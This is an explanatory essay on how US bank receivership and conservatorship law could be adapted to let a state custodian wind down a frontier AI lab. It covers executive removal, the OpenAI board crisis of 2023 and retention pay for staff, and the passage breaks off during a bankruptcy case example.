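# Replacing management, retaining key staff and the receiver's own expertise: could a state custodian run down an AI lab?

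## What a custodian takes over, and what it does not

When a bank fails in the United States, a government agency takes legal control of it from its owners and managers. The agency removes some executives, pays other staff to stay, and has its own officials direct the work until it sells or closes the bank. Another federal agency has run two very large mortgage companies on similar terms since 2008. Most other insolvent companies go through a slower, court-supervised process.

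A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Suppose a government decided that such a lab should stop developing more capable models and wind down in an orderly way. Someone would have to run the company in the meantime, secure its existing models, look after customers for a while and bring the research to an end. Bank receivership is an obvious place to look for a method. Whether that method would work for an AI lab depends mostly on the lab's staff, because of what a takeover legally transfers.

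### Receivers, conservators and bridge banks

"Custodian" here means any person or agency that has legal control of a firm in place of its owners and managers. The term covers both receivers and conservators.

A receiver takes control of a firm to collect, sell or close down what the firm owns. For failed US banks, the receiver is almost always the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which Congress created in 1933 to insure bank deposits. According to the FDIC's 2025 *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook*, its job as receiver is to market and liquidate the failed bank's assets and distribute the proceeds to the creditors.

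A conservator takes control of a firm to keep it operating while its condition improves. Banks are seldom put into conservatorship. *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures* (Carpenter and Contino, 2023) repeats a count of only two banks resolved that way between 1934 and 2005. By contrast, the Resolution Trust Corporation, a temporary agency that dealt with insolvent savings institutions from 1989 to 1995, held them in conservatorship first. This gave it the time and the control over their deposit and loan systems that it needed to sell their branches separately. The best-known conservatorships are those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two mortgage-finance companies that the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) took over in September 2008.

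A bridge bank is a temporary bank that carries on a failed bank's business until the FDIC can sell it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, charters the bridge bank. The FDIC controls it for two years at first and can extend that by up to three more. Most bridge banks last a much shorter time. When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, the FDIC moved their deposits and nearly all their assets into two bridge banks, which opened the following Monday. It had buyers for both within about two weeks. First Republic Bank, which failed that May, needed no bridge bank because JPMorgan Chase bought it the day it closed.

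Winding down a lab would combine the roles of receiver and conservator. The aim would be a receiver's, since the lab's work is supposed to end, but much of the daily business would be a conservator's, guarding valuable property and keeping some services running for months, perhaps longer. This combination has some precedent in law, as Congress allowed the FHFA to become conservator or receiver for the purpose of "reorganizing, rehabilitating, or winding up" a company's affairs.

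### Succession to the firm's powers

In every one of these takeovers, the legal basis is that the custodian succeeds to the shareholders' powers. It does so without buying the firm or needing a shareholder vote.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Act, at 12 U.S.C. 1821(d), is the model. When the FDIC becomes a bank's conservator or receiver, it takes on "by operation of law" all the rights, titles, powers and privileges of the bank, and those that any stockholder, officer or director had with respect to the bank and its assets. "By operation of law" means that the transfer happens automatically on appointment, without a deed or anyone's consent. The FDIC may then run the bank with all the powers of its shareholders, directors and officers.

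Congress used nearly the same words in the Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 2008. Under its succession clause, now in *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities* (12 U.S.C. 4617(b)), the FHFA "immediately" succeeds to the powers of the company and its stockholders, officers and directors. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also contains the clause, now in the U.S. Code's *Powers and duties of the Corporation*, for large financial companies whose ordinary bankruptcy would threaten financial stability.

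The FDIC describes a receiver as stepping into the shoes of the failed bank. Someone who takes over a firm in this way gets only the rights the firm already had. Congress gave bank receivers some further powers that the failed bank lacked. For example, a receiver can put lawsuits on hold for up to 90 days and repudiate burdensome contracts, and no court may issue an injunction to stop it selling assets. These extra powers concern property, claims and contracts, and none of them compels anyone to work.

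An employer normally has a claim to the work its staff have agreed to do only for as long as they stay, and they may resign. A custodian inherits the same position. It gains the firm's property, contracts and authority to give orders, but no right to the labour of employees who resign.

The rules on employment contracts in US receiverships are consistent with this. According to the government's brief in *Battista v. FDIC* (Department of Justice), the FDIC may repudiate employment contracts. Under an FDIC regulation for large financial companies (FDIC, 2021), a receiver that accepts services under a personal service agreement before repudiating it must honour the agreement's terms and pay for the services as an administrative expense of the receivership. Neither rule obliges the employee to keep working. Other parts of the law can restrict, within limits, where a former employee works next,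 but such restrictions do not require the employee to return.

At Freddie Mac, for example, the powers that the FHFA acquired as conservator in 2008 put it in a position to control potentially every aspect of the company, according to the FHFA Office of Inspector General's *FHFA's Approval of Senior Executive Succession Planning at Freddie Mac* (2019). The agency kept certain significant decisions for itself but handed general governance and day-to-day matters back to the board and the executives, citing efficiency and savings, among other reasons. The directors now owed their duties to the conservator alone.

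In 2018, as Freddie Mac's chief executive prepared to retire, the board warned the FHFA that at least one senior executive could be a "flight risk". The FHFA later told its inspectors that the company's president intended to leave if the board did not choose him for the top job. The board chose him, and the FHFA approved. The board had identified him as a successor well before, so the threat may not have decided the choice. But although the FHFA had held every power of Freddie Mac's shareholders, directors and officers for ten years, it still had to plan for the possibility that he would leave.

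### What a frontier lab consists of

How much this matters depends on how much of the firm's value lies in its staff. A bank's main assets are loans, and borrowers owe the same money no matter who works at the bank. By contrast, the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the leading US labs as embedded in cloud contracts, chip purchases, energy deals and the market for research labour, among other things. The table sorts a lab's main components by what would happen to them if a custodian took over under a succession clause like those for banks.

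| Component | What it is | Does it pass to the custodian? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The file of numbers that makes up a trained model | Yes, as property. Copies already outside the firm stay outside |
| Code | Software for training, testing and serving models | Yes |
| Data | Training material, customer records, results of past experiments | Yes where the lab owns it; licensed material comes with the licence's terms |
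| Computing capacity | Chips the lab owns, and chips it rents from cloud companies | Owned chips pass. For rented chips, the contract passes |
| Money | Cash, and sums that customers owe | Yes. Future investment is up to the investors |
| Staff knowledge | What researchers and engineers know about making the rest work | Only the part that somebody has written down |

Two of these rows need more explanation. The first is rented computing capacity. Many commercial contracts let a supplier terminate if its customer becomes insolvent. Under bank law, a supplier cannot enforce such a clause against a receiver, and even if the bank had already defaulted, the receiver can block termination for 90 days. A law for AI labs that copied these rules would prevent a cloud company from switching off the machines on the day of the takeover.

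A custodian winding a lab down might have more use for the opposite power, the power to cancel contracts. It would want to stop large training runs, and it might have inherited long commitments to pay for the chips to run them. A bank receiver can repudiate a burdensome contract, normally within about 180 days, and then owes only actual direct damages, which exclude the supplier's lost profits. The same rule would give a government a cheap way out of a computing contract, but the cloud company would bear much of the cost and would presumably fight any bill that contained the rule.

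The row for weights is the other one where the comparison with banking fails. Once the FDIC holds a bank's loans, nobody else can collect on them. Weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Taking legal title to the original does not recover copies that staff, partners or thieves have made. The custodian would need to find out how many copies there were, and the engineers who moved the files would be the best people to ask.

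Some of what a lab's staff know is recorded in documents, code comments and experiment logs, which a custodian would own from the first day. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and nobody has fully written down, so the custodian would lose it if the staff left.

Losing key researchers would hurt any government that took over a lab, though the harm depends on what the government wants. According to the Cairo Review, a nationalised Chinese lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. A state that wants to end the AI race rather than win it has less reason to mind slow progress inside the lab, but the researchers who leave may carry on the same work at a rival or in a company of their own. The research would then continue even though the custodian had stopped the lab.

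Whether custody is a workable way to wind down an AI lab depends on whether the custodian can keep the staff it needs and whether it knows enough to understand what it controls. It may need to keep people either because the wind-down cannot proceed without them or because a competitor would gain from hiring them. The two problems are partly independent. Even if every researcher stayed, an official who could not tell a safety test from a training run would still sign whatever the staff put in front of him. But the less the custodian knows, the more staff it has to keep, and the more bargaining power they have over their terms.

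### No custodian for AI labs yet

No state appears to have put a frontier AI lab into receivership or conservatorship, and, judging by the scope of existing laws, no US statute appears to provide for it. The FDIC's powers under 12 U.S.C. 1821 cover insured banks and savings institutions, and the FHFA's cover Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks. Dodd-Frank's receivership provisions cover financial companies. An AI company that ran out of money could enter ordinary bankruptcy, but that process exists to deal with debts, and a lab that alarmed a government might be solvent.

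Congress could write a new statute that borrows the succession clause, but it could not sensibly borrow all the provisions around it. Most of the grounds on which a regulator may appoint a custodian for a bank or a mortgage company are financial, such as too little capital or probable losses. The few that would suit an AI lab better are wilful violation of a final cease-and-desist order, concealment of records from inspectors, and the consent of the firm's own board.

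The custodian's duty would be harder to borrow from banking law. When the FDIC sells a failed bank's assets, the law requires it to maximise the net present value of what it gets for them and to ensure adequate competition among bidders. Under that rule, an AI lab's custodian would have to auction the weights and code to the highest bidder, probably another frontier lab. A wind-down statute would have to require the custodian to accept less than the assets could fetch, and creditors and shareholders would ask who would make up the difference.

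By mid-2026, public debate had moved towards state control of AI labs but had not reached custody. The Cairo Review judged that the United States was not close to formal nationalisation, but that "soft nationalization", in which government influence over labs grows while they stay in private hands, was already under way. Its evidence included a June executive order that set up voluntary 30-day government access to new models before release, a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentioned "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, and President Trump's interest in public equity stakes in the leading labs. It expected a direct takeover to raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law that nobody could resolve quickly.

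## Removing executives

When a custodian takes over a firm, outsiders usually notice the chief executive's departure first. News reports call this "removal", but the word covers four different losses, and an executive can suffer one without the others. The table gives the US legal basis for each.

| What the executive loses | Legal basis | What the agency must show about the executive |
|---|---|---|
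| Authority to run the firm | Succession on appointment: 12 U.S.C. 1821(d) for banks, 4617(b) for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 5390(a) for large financial companies | Nothing |
| The job | The board's power to dismiss, which the custodian inherits, and the power to repudiate contracts | Usually nothing |
| Pay | Limits on golden parachutes under 12 U.S.C. 1828(k); recovery of past pay under Title II of Dodd-Frank | For recovery of past pay, substantial responsibility for the failure |
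| The right to work in the industry | 12 U.S.C. 1818(e) for banks; section 213 of Dodd-Frank for large financial companies | Misconduct, its effects, and dishonesty or disregard for the firm's safety |

### How each loss happens

The succession clause takes authority from every executive, even those the custodian hopes to keep, but the custodian may then let them exercise some of it. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, the FDIC as receiver of a large financial company may let any director or officer exercise any function. A chief executive could stay on at the same salary, with only as much authority as the custodian allowed.

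Dismissing an executive takes a further decision about that individual. The custodian holds the board's power to dismiss officers, so it does not need to prove misconduct, and it can repudiate an employment contract that has years left to run. In most takeovers the custodian chooses whether to dismiss executives, but under Title II of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which covers the failure of large financial companies, the FDIC must ensure that the managers and directors "responsible for the failed condition" of the company are removed.

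The law treats pay that an executive has yet to receive differently from pay already received. Section 1828(k) of the U.S. Code lets the FDIC prohibit or limit golden parachutes (payments for leaving) once a bank is insolvent, under a custodian's control or officially in "troubled condition". The FDIC may consider, among other factors, whether the recipient was substantially responsible for the insolvency and whether the payment reflects compensation earned over their years at the bank.

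The Code of Federal Regulations' *Golden Parachute and Indemnification Payments* (2021) sets out the detailed rules. They exempt ordinary pensions and, up to a year's base pay, severance schemes open to all staff on equal terms. A troubled bank may promise severance to an outsider it hires to rescue it if the regulators consent in writing. That consent does not bind a receiver, who may refuse to pay. Under a similar rule, anyone hired to turn round a troubled AI lab would risk losing the promised severance if the state took over the lab.

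Copying the golden-parachute rules into a law on AI labs would also create a problem for wind-downs. The rules cover payments that fall due on or after the end of employment. A retention award, which is money promised to an employee for staying until a set date or event, might fall due just as the job ends if that event is the lab's closure. Congress would need to write an exception for these awards.

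The FDIC can sue under Title II to recover up to two years' pay from executives, and more in cases of fraud. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Recoupment of compensation from senior executives and directors* requires that the executive failed to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and that this failure caused a loss that materially contributed to the company's collapse. The FDIC may presume that both conditions are met for the chair, chief executive, president and chief financial officer, and for anyone it has removed under Title II as responsible for the company's collapse.

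A chief executive can rebut the presumption that comes with the post by proving that they acted with proper care. Someone the FDIC has removed as responsible must instead prove that they caused no loss that materially contributed to the failure, which is often harder. So if the FDIC calls a manager "responsible" when dismissing them, it also puts two years of their pay at risk. The U.S. Code, however, requires the FDIC to weigh the money and the deterrent effect against the cost of recovering the pay.

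The FDIC handled the bank failures of 2023 under ordinary bank law, which has no equivalent two-year rule. A bill called the RECOUP Act would have created one for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, supported the bill's pay-recovery provision, but the law firm Davis Polk called it unnecessary and unwise in *Strict liability for bank leadership* (2024).

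An industry ban, a regulator's order barring a named person from an entire industry, is the hardest of the four to impose. The FDIC's manual *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions* (2022) divides the test under section 1818(e) into misconduct, effect and culpability. Misconduct can be a breach of law, an unsafe banking practice or a breach of fiduciary duty. It must have harmed the bank, endangered depositors' interests or enriched the individual. The FDIC must also prove personal dishonesty or "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety or soundness, and a job title alone is not enough to show this. The order covers every insured bank, though regulators can let the person take a particular job at a particular bank.

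Section 213 of Dodd-Frank, codified in the U.S. Code as *Ban on Certain Activities by Senior Executives and Directors*, has a similar test for large financial companies. The executive must have benefited from misconduct that contributed to the company's failure. The resulting ban lasts at least two years and covers every financial company.

These bans punish misconduct, so section 1818(e) would not reach someone who trained a large model when that was lawful, even if the government wanted to stop them from rebuilding a lab elsewhere. Bank regulators also know which firms a banned person must stay out of, because a bank needs official approval to take insured deposits. The FHFA's version, in the U.S. Code's *Removal and prohibition authority*, applies to an "industry" of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, the Federal Home Loan Banks and the office that raises those banks' funds. By contrast, nobody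 needs a charter to open an AI company, and a banned founder could do much the same work at a cloud company or a hedge fund. A ban for AI researchers would have to define the forbidden work, perhaps as training models with more than a certain amount of computing power, and some agency would have to check compliance.

### Responsibility at a solvent lab

Title II's duty to remove responsible managers assumes that the firm has failed, so the FDIC can ask who caused the losses. If the state seizes a solvent lab for safety reasons, there may be no losses to trace, and "responsible" would need another meaning.

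It could mean that the executive broke a rule or ignored a warning, for example by releasing a model after the lab's own tests had shown it to be dangerous, or by hiding an incident from inspectors. Bank law has a similar standard. The FDIC treats deliberate conduct in the face of known, abnormal risks as wilful disregard, and its staff consider whether the person failed to heed auditors or regulators. An AI version would have to consider risks to public safety instead of risks to the bank's soundness. The evidence would often be in test reports and internal messages, which the custodian would own. But the test might not apply to anyone, since a government could decide that a lab's next model was too dangerous to build even though everyone at the lab had obeyed the law.

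Alternatively, the responsible managers could be everyone who chose to build more capable models. That was the company's purpose, so the category would include the entire leadership, the directors who approved the budgets and probably the head of research. It might also include safety managers who joined to make the models less dangerous. The bank rules in the Code of Federal Regulations exempt from the presumption of responsibility any executive hired within the last two years to stop the company's finances from deteriorating further. A similar exemption for AI labs would cover a safety chief who had arrived recently, but not one who had been there from the beginning.

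Willingness to carry out the wind-down would probably be a better test for dismissal than responsibility. A chief executive who believes that the lab must reach the next generation of models before its rivals is a bad choice to close it, even if they have done nothing wrong. Dismissing an executive for unwillingness would not require a finding of fault, and the executive should not lose past pay or face a ban without separate proof of misconduct.

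This would also make the takeover easier. Executives who expect to lose their savings and careers have strong reasons to fight it or to leave before it happens. Title II already makes a similar concession to directors, who are not liable to shareholders or creditors if they consent in good faith to a receiver's appointment. But a test that does not require fault lets a custodian dismiss people for almost any reason, including politics.

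### Replacements in 2008, 2023 and 2025

When the FHFA took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac on 7 September 2008, its director, James Lockhart, announced that the chief executives, Daniel Mudd and Richard Syron, would leave but that he had asked them to stay on to help with the transition. National Mortgage News' *FHFA, Treasury in Historic Takeover of Fannie and Freddie* described the departures as dismissals.

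Lockhart had replacements ready. Herb Allison, a former president of Merrill Lynch who had most recently run the pension fund TIAA-CREF, went to Fannie Mae. David Moffett, a former executive of the bank U.S. Bancorp, went to Freddie Mac. ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Places Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Into Conservatorship* (2008) added that each would have a new non-executive chairman to support him.

The agency dealt with severance separately. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition and withholding of executive compensation* already allowed it to prohibit golden parachutes at the two companies. The FHFA's *Conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (2008) lists a rule on these payments that the agency issued nine days after the takeover.

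The FHFA wanted almost everyone else to stay. The FHFA (2009) later called the employees the companies' "most important asset" and described retention programmes for senior managers and ordinary staff. Both new chief executives soon left. Moffett resigned in March 2009, after about six months, and Allison left in April to run the Treasury's financial rescue programme. Both companies kept operating because buying and guaranteeing mortgages did not depend on who the chief executive was.

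Mudd became chief executive of Fortress, an investment firm, in 2009. This did no harm from the FHFA's point of view, because the mortgages and the systems for handling them were still at Fannie Mae, and Mudd could not recreate the company at Fortress. But the head of an AI lab who moved to a well-funded competitor might recreate much of the lab there.

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its chief executive, Greg Becker, lost his post, and the FDIC put Tim Mayopoulos in charge of the bridge bank. Mayopoulos came from outside the bank, but he had spent nine years at Fannie Mae while a federal agency controlled it as conservator. He joined as general counsel in 2009 and was chief executive from 2012 until October 2018, according to a report on the search for his successor (FHFA Office of Inspector General, 2019).

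He also had a limited task at the bridge bank, which was to reassure depositors and keep the business running for the two weeks or so the FDIC needed to find a buyer. FDIC closing teams routinely work with a failed bank's employees, and the staff had little reason to demand the return of the man who was in charge when the bank collapsed.

A custodian for an AI lab would struggle to find an outside executive like Mayopoulos. Banking has many retired executives, some of whom have gained practice from decades of bank failures. Few people have run a frontier lab, and most of them work for competitors. Bringing one of them in would give a rival's executive access to the lab's unpublished research. An executive from another industry would avoid that conflict but would depend on the lab's staff for almost every technical judgement.

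In March 2025 the FHFA's new director, William Pulte, replaced many of the directors of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and made himself chairman of both boards. Freddie Mac's chief executive, Diana Reid, lost her job within days, and Fannie Mae's, Priscilla Almodovar, left in October. Both companies were profitable, and the FHFA did not have to show that anyone had managed them badly. The changes gave a new administration direct control over the companies' policy.

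Fannie Mae's board described the legal position accurately in 2018 when, according to the FHFA Office of Inspector General, it told the agency that the chief executive effectively worked for the FHFA's director, and "at the pleasure of" that person. The director's term was about to end, and the board warned that candidates would want to know who the next director would be before they considered the job. A congressional cap on the chief executive's pay also made recruitment harder.

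An AI lab's custodian would have the same trouble, and presidential control would not always help the wind-down. If the wind-down lasted past an election, a new president could replace the official closing the lab with one who wanted to restart it. The weights, code and many of the staff would still be there. Congress could guard against this by giving the custodian a fixed term and writing the purpose of the takeover into the statute, although a later Congress could change either.

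### OpenAI, November 2023

Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow their old chief executive out, but no large part of the staff did so at Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or Silicon Valley Bank.

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Three senior researchers resigned that night. By Monday morning the directors had appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, had meanwhile offered to put Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman in charge of a new AI research group.

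That day the staff published a letter demanding that the directors reinstate Altman and resign. They warned that they might otherwise join him at Microsoft, which they said had assured them of jobs for everyone. About 500 people signed at first, and soon more than 700 of roughly 770 had. One was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a new board that kept only one of the four directors.

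Nobody knows how many of the 700 would have carried out the letter's threat. Signing carried little risk, and refusing may have been awkward once most colleagues had signed. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors had been preparing to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Still, the directors had to act on the threat as it stood, and so would a custodian.

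The directors had taken away Altman's authority and his job, but they had no say over where he worked next. A ban like those bank regulators use might have blocked Microsoft's offer to him personally, but it would have been hard to obtain. A lack of candour might count towards dishonesty, but the agency would also have to prove misconduct and either harm or personal gain. The FHFA can suspend someone immediately if it finds this necessary to protect the company, but it normally holds the hearing 30 to 60 days after giving notice. A law firm's review for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. A ban on Altman also would not have stopped more than 700 other people from leaving.

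Investors would have much less influence over a state custodian than they had over OpenAI's directors, who were private individuals and could be persuaded to resign. An agency with a statutory appointment cannot give way so easily, and shareholders whose powers have passed to it have no board to lobby. They would have to go to the courts or to Congress, which would take much longer.

A wind-down custodian would also care less about the company's survival. In their letter, the staff complained that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", and they offered this as evidence that the board was unfit to govern. A custodian ordered to end the lab's development work would be carrying out a task close to destroying the company.

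The OpenAI staff's threat to join Microsoft was more serious than a threat to stop work, because it would have moved the research to a company with its own data centres and a licence to use OpenAI's technology. A custodian that wants the research to end gains nothing if the same team resumes it at another company. The threat might be more credible in a wind-down. OpenAI's staff had valuable shares and unfinished projects to protect if Altman came back, whereas employees of a closing lab would give up much less by leaving.

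Governments have some power over the labs that departing staff might join, which OpenAI's directors lacked. A state could restrict training at every domestic lab at the same time, so that researchers could not resume the work by moving to another one. If it took over a single lab while rivals carried on, it would be in almost exactly the same position as the directors. Even a nationwide restriction would not cover employers abroad.

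A state custodian would also have political superiors, who can reverse its decisions. According to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026), Nvidia's board accepted the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 and reinstated him eleven days later, after more than 200,000 people had signed a letter of support. The organisers identified about 10,000 of the signatories as employees. The board attributed its decision to talks with Huang and information from government officials rather than to the staff, and CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026) quoted President Trump's public praise for the decision. The episode is therefore better evidence of political interest in who runs an AI company than of employees' power.

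### The founder-scientist

In a bank, the manager the custodian wants to remove is usually not the expert it needs to keep. The FDIC can dismiss the chief executive and keep the staff who run the payment systems. AI labs often have founders who are both manager and expert. Sutskever was a co-founder, a director and the chief scientist of OpenAI. Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, where he is chief executive.

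A custodian could take away a founder's authority and try to keep the founder, but the founder may resign. OpenAI's directors tried this with Brockman when they dismissed Altman. They removed Brockman as chairman of the board and announced that he would remain the company's president, reporting to the new chief executive. He resigned within hours. The FHFA's arrangement with Mudd and Syron was less demanding, since they only had to help their successors settle in.

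A custodian could offer the founder a contract as a technical adviser. The founder would continue to answer questions but would lose the power to approve training runs, hire and direct staff, as well as any access that would let them copy the weights. Title II might allow something similar, since the U.S. Code requires the FDIC to remove responsible "management" and separately lets it contract for assistance. However, the pay-recovery rules would make this harder, because once the FDIC had removed the founder as responsible, it could presume that its new adviser owed back two years' compensation.

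A statute for AI labs could let the custodian waive such claims in return for cooperation. This would be somewhat unfair. The people who had done most to create the danger would probably get the best terms, because they knew the most.

An adviser without formal authority may still have a lot of influence. Staff who have worked under a founder for years will keep asking what the founder thinks. If officials cannot check technical answers themselves, a founder who opposes the wind-down can slow it by telling them that each step is riskier or more complicated than it is. Outside the lab, the same person could raise money and recruit former colleagues, as Sutskever did when he left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded a new lab.

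Which of these is worse depends on what the custodian needs the founder for. Engineers well below the top do much of the practical work of a wind-down, such as finding copies of the weights, shutting off training runs and keeping existing services secure. The founder's rarer knowledge is about which research directions are worth pursuing next. A custodian that won't pursue any of them has little use for that knowledge, but a competitor would pay a great deal for it. In many cases, the founder would therefore be a key employee mainly because of where they might go and who might follow. An advisory contract would be a clumsy way to deal with that. The custodian might do better to let the founder leave, pay them not to do certain work elsewhere, and save its retention awards for the engineers.

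## Retention pay: how receivers and closing businesses keep staff

A custodian cannot order employees to stay, so it has to pay them to. It usually does this with a retention award, which employees receive if they stay until a set date or event and normally lose entirely if they resign even a week earlier.

A retention award pays people to stay, a performance bonus rewards good work or a good result, and severance compensates people for losing their jobs. The title of Herman's *Pay to Stay, Pay to Perform, or Pay to Go?*, a law-review article on executive pay in bankruptcy, refers to all three.

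When a business is closing, severance and retention awards are hard to tell apart. Severance can also keep people at work if they know that their jobs will end and that they will lose the money if they resign first. A retention award due on the last day goes to the same people at the same time. The label still matters because US law bans some of these payments for some executives, caps others and leaves the rest to a judge or an agency. An employer that wants to pay an executive therefore has a reason to choose the label that faces the fewest restrictions.

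### What makes an employee stay

Suppose an engineer earns $20,000 a month at a company that is about to close. A competitor offers her $30,000 a month, but her employer needs her for another six months. She would give up $60,000 by staying, so her retention award has to be larger than that. If she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that she will never receive the money, the award has to exceed $90,000.

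To put this generally, let *w* be an employee's monthly pay now, *v* the pay on offer elsewhere, *T* the number of months until the award falls due, *A* the award, and *p* the employee's estimate of the probability of receiving it. Let *L* be anything else that waiting would cost, such as a signing bonus that the competitor will withdraw. On money alone, the employee stays if

*pA* > (*v* − *w*)*T* + *L*

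People also stay out of loyalty or because moving house is a nuisance, and they leave because a closing company is a gloomy place to work. The inequality leaves out these motives, but it shows why the end date matters so much. *T* shrinks over time while the award stays the same size, so the award gives staff the least reason to stay just after the announcement, when recruiters are calling, and the most in the final weeks. Once it falls due, it gives them no further reason to stay. If the closure then needs another six months, the employer has to offer another award.

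A vague end date is expensive for the same reason. If the award is due "when the wind-down is complete", employees have to guess *T*, and cautious ones will guess high.

The value of *p* depends on who makes the promise. A failing company's promise is worth little, because a receiver can repudiate its contracts. A new promise from the custodian, backed by public money, is much safer. But staff will trust the custodian's next deadline less if they have already seen it extend one.

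### The FDIC's offer to Silicon Valley Bank's staff

Silicon Valley Bank had 8,528 employees at the end of 2022. The FDIC took it over on Friday 10 March 2023 and emailed the staff late that day, under the heading "Employee Retention". It offered them 45 days of employment at one and a half times their salary, according to Nguyen and Schroeder's *Silicon Valley Bank staff offered 45 days of work*. Hourly workers would get double pay for overtime, and the FDIC would let the employees go after the 45 days, according to Bloomberg's *SVB's New Owner, the FDIC, Gives Workers 45 Days of Employment* (2023).

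An FDIC spokesperson told Bloomberg that asking employees to work with the agency during a resolution was "standard practice" and one of the first things it did on becoming receiver. The spokesperson was referring only to the request, so the comment does not show that the FDIC always pays staff 50% more.

The sums were small. An extra half of salary for 45 days is about 6% of a year's pay, or roughly $9,200 for someone earning $150,000. That could be enough because the period was so short, and many people would have needed several weeks to find another job anyway. Some also had reason to hope that a buyer would keep them on after the 45 days.

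The press reports describe a higher rate of pay, with no lump sum at the end. If that is right, an employee who left on day 20 kept the extra money for the first 20 days. A higher rate gives staff less reason to stay to the end than a true retention award does, but they can easily trust that they will get it because the money arrives in their next pay packet.

An AI lab's custodian could make almost the same offer for the first six weeks. The custodian will not know on the first night which employees matter, and would not have to guess if it made the offer to everyone. But a lab's wind-down might have barely started after 45 days, and no buyer would be coming to hire the staff.

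### Section 503(c) of the Bankruptcy Code

Congress has been much stricter about retention pay in ordinary bankruptcy. Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while it deals with its debts. The existing managers usually remain in charge, so they may be proposing retention awards for themselves.

Until 2005, judges mostly approved retention pay at bankrupt companies. Holland & Knight (2006), a law firm, wrote that these companies "bribed" employees to stay when better-paying and more stable competitors were hiring them away. Courts asked only whether a retention plan reflected sound business judgment, and they deferred heavily to the company's board. In 2005, Congress added section 503(c) to the Bankruptcy Code.

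The section deals separately with payments to stay, severance, and everything else outside the ordinary course of business. Its strictest rules apply to "insiders", who include directors, officers, anyone in control of the company, and their relatives. As the text in Cooley's *Section 503(c) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* (2007) sets out, a company may pay an insider to stay only if a court finds evidence that:

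- the payment is essential to keeping the person, because they have a genuine job offer from another business at the same or higher pay;
- the person's services are "essential to the survival of the business"; and
- the payment is no more than ten times the average payment of a similar kind to non-management employees in the same calendar year.

If non-management employees received no such payments that year, the limit is 25% of any similar payment the insider received in the previous year. Severance for insiders has its own ten-times limit and must be part of a scheme that covers all full-time employees.

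Under the ten-times cap, a company that pays retention awards averaging $6,000 to 200 non-management employees may pay an executive up to $60,000. To pay one executive $2 million, it would have to raise the employees' average award to $200,000, at a cost of $40 million.

Now suppose the 200 are 20 engineers who get $100,000 each and 180 other employees who get $5,000 each. The average is $14,500, so the cap is $145,000. If the company had paid only the engineers, the average would have been $100,000 and the cap $1 million. A company that spreads awards more widely among its staff therefore faces a tighter limit on its executives.

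The fallback rule can be even stricter. It limits a retention payment to a quarter of what the executive received the year before, so someone who received $300,000 last year could get $75,000 this year, and someone who received nothing would presumably get nothing.

#### Survival of a business that is closing

Section 503(c) would apply directly if an insolvent lab went into ordinary bankruptcy. Congress might also borrow from it when writing a law on AI labs. In either case the survival test would be a problem, because in a wind-down the business is not supposed to survive.

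On a literal reading of the test, a closing company may not pay any insider to stay, because nobody's services are essential to its survival. Another reading is that Congress wrote the rule only for companies that intend to continue, so it does not apply to those that are closing. FLYi, a bankrupt airline company, argued for the second reading in 2005. Whiteford's *Employee Compensation Programs*, a law firm's survey of court decisions, explains that the judge never decided the point because FLYi settled with the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who monitors bankruptcies. In a different case, a judge approved a retention plan because the employees were "working themselves out of a job in facilitating an orderly liquidation".

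Neither reading suits an AI lab. The literal reading would stop the custodian from paying an officer who knew where every copy of the weights was. The other would leave no special limit on what insiders could get. A statute could avoid the problem by basing the test on whether someone's services are essential to completing the wind-down.

Requiring a rival offer is worse. It makes some sense at an ordinary company, where it stops executives from getting money just by hinting that they might leave. At an AI lab, it would send the most senior people to competitors for written offers, and some would want to accept them.

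The insider rules would not, however, cover most of a lab's research staff. They apply to a founder who sits on the board, but not to a researcher who holds no office and has no control over the company, even if that researcher earns more than the chief financial officer.

#### Everyone else

For people who are not insiders, the test is whether "the facts and circumstances of the case" justify the payment. In practice, this is close to the old business-judgment test. The closure of Dewey & LeBoeuf, a New York law firm, is an example of the test applied in a wind-down.

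The law firm Dewey & LeBoeuf had employed more than 1,400 lawyers in the years before it filed for bankruptcy in May 2012. When it filed, it expected to ask about 90 employees to stay and help close it. Judge Glenn recorded in *In re Dewey & LeBoeuf LLP* that only 52 remained when the firm asked permission for a retention plan, and 48 by the hearing on 25 July. They were collecting unpaid bills, disposing of hundreds of thousands of boxes of client files and recovering the firm's property from former offices.

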